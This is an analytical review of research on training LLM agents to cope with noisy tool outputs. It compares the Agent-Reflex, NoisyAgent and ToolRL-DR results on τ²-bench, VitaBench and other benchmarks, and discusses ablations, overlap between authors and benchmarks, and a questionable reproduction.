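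The researchers then used the rules to create example runs for Qwen3-8B. In one method, they returned the environment to the moment before a mistake, showed the model the rule and let it continue. In another, the model restarted the task with the rule. In a third, a simulated user turned the rule into a correction such as "You haven't checked whether the first booking went through." Some of these corrections were deliberately wrong, so that the agent wouldn't learn to accept everything a user tells it. The researchers kept only runs that completed the task, and removed the rule from the prompt before training. The final set had about 54,000 runs, including ordinary successes.

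In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model also scores its own actions with and without the rule:

$$\delta = \log \pi(a \mid h, \text{rule}) - \log \pi(a \mid h)$$

If the rule raises the probability of looking up a booking from 0.2 to 0.6, $\delta$ is about 1.1. Training then makes that action more likely without the rule, so the deployed agent doesn't need the rules in its prompt. Actions with a smaller or negative $\delta$ get less weight.

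The resulting 8-billion-parameter agent scored 45.9 on the noisy version of τ²-bench and 12.3 on the noisy version of VitaBench. Leaving out the examples that continue from a mistake lowered these scores to 41.3 and 8.9, the largest drop from removing any part of the training. Leaving out the comparison with and without the rule instead lowered the scores to 43.7 and 9.5.

All of these versions were still trained with noise, so the experiment shows the value of the recovery examples but not of the noisy rollouts. Much of Agent-Reflex's high score under tool noise also reflects its general ability. It scored 62.1 on τ²-bench with clean tools and 38.4 with tool noise, a loss of 23.7 points, or 38%. EnvScaler-8B, whose task collection Agent-Reflex reused for reinforcement learning, fell from 37.9 to 20.8, a loss of 17.1 points, or 45%.

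### Results under noise

Chen and colleagues compare NoisyAgent more directly with the same GSPO method using clean rollouts. The table shows their results averaged over six kinds of tasks from τ²-bench and VitaBench.

| Model and training | Clean tests | Noisy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no added training | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, clean GSPO | 28.6 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, NoisyAgent | 29.9 | 25.9 |
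| Qwen3-32B, no added training | 28.7 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, clean GSPO | 35.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, NoisyAgent | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Clean GSPO training improved the noisy scores but widened the gap between clean and noisy scores. For the smaller model, the gap grew from about 4.5 points to 6.5, compared with about 4 for NoisyAgent. NoisyAgent scored higher than clean GSPO on all six kinds of noisy tasks at both model sizes, by an average of 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger one.

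These gains are probably larger than a team would see with unfamiliar noise. The noisy tests come from AgentNoiseBench, which shares eight of NoisyAgent's twelve authors. All seven kinds of noise in NoisyAgent's method correspond to categories in that benchmark. Chen and colleagues describe the training tasks as synthetic in the main text, but an appendix lists the τ²-bench and VitaBench domains as their source. Dong and colleagues also state that NoisyAgent trained on the domains in which it was tested. The experiment shows that agents can learn to handle noise much like the noise they trained on, which is useful but easier than handling the faults of an unfamiliar service.

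Agent-Reflex provides a somewhat more independent test, because its errors came from other benchmarks and it wasn't trained in AgentNoiseBench's environments. It scored 29.1 overall on that benchmark, against 25.9 for NoisyAgent. The advantage came entirely from τ²-bench, since NoisyAgent scored higher on the noisy VitaBench tasks (14.2 against 12.3). Tat-Seng Chua co-wrote all three papers.

NoisyAgent training also changed how the smaller model worked. In noisy retail tasks, the NoisyAgent-trained model made 11.4 tool calls on average, compared with 13.7 after clean GSPO. It wrote about twice as much text to the user but reasoned for about the same length. In one task, a customer wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse from two orders. The untrained model found both orders and got her confirmation, but then began recommending desk lamps and never made the returns. The NoisyAgent-trained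 model made both returns. Among 23 noisy retail tasks that only the NoisyAgent-trained model solved, the untrained model had gathered the necessary information in 78% but failed to take the decisive action. This analysis compares NoisyAgent training with no training, so clean training might have fixed many of the same failures.

### Does noise also help on clean tasks?

Chen and colleagues report that training with noise also improves performance on clean tasks, and suggest that the extra difficulty teaches more general habits. NoisyAgent beat GSPO training without noise on all six kinds of clean tasks at both model sizes, with an average gain of 1.3 points for the smaller model and 1.8 for the larger. Each difference is small, but the consistent direction makes a modest benefit plausible.

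Repeated tests of one trained model can't show how much the result would vary between training runs. Training the smaller model took 32 specialised processors roughly three to five days, so repeating it several times would be expensive. Also, the evidence for gains on clean tasks comes from the domains in which NoisyAgent trained.

Dong and colleagues tested their own reproduction of NoisyAgent on other benchmarks, with mixed results.

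| Clean benchmark | Qwen3-8B before training | Reproduced NoisyAgent |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| ACEBench | 54.0 | 52.0 |
| ToolSandbox | 69.1 | 71.5 |

ACEBench and ToolSandbox also test tool use. The drop on ACEBench is weak evidence of harm, because the scores appear to come from a test of 50 tasks, where each task would be worth 2 points. The model also improved on multi-turn tasks, from 36.7% to 53.3%, but fell from 80% to 50% on the rest of the test.

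The loss on BFCL is larger. About half of it comes from one group of mostly simple requests, where accuracy fell from 90.2% to 65.4%. The model may have become better at long conversations and worse at producing a single correct call. Training on a narrow set of tasks could cause this, with or without noise.

The reproduction's three τ²-bench scores match those in the original paper to the decimal, which would be very unlikely for a newly trained model. Dong and colleagues probably quoted those scores and tested their own version only where the original paper had no results.

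These results challenge the claim that NoisyAgent improves tool use in general, but they don't show that noise caused the losses, because the comparison lacks a second model trained on the same tasks with clean tools. Agent-Reflex improved on both tests, reaching 52.9 on BFCL and 78.0 on ACEBench, so noise in training doesn't have to harm performance with clean tools. But Agent-Reflex also learned from tens of thousands of example runs, so its gains don't show that noise helped.

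ToolRL-DR provides the comparison that the reproduction lacks, at least for single requests. It compares a clean-trained model with two noise-trained versions that differ only in their training data. Training with noise made no measurable difference to clean accuracy, which ranged from 63.8 to 65.8% across the three models, with a margin of error of 6.5 points.
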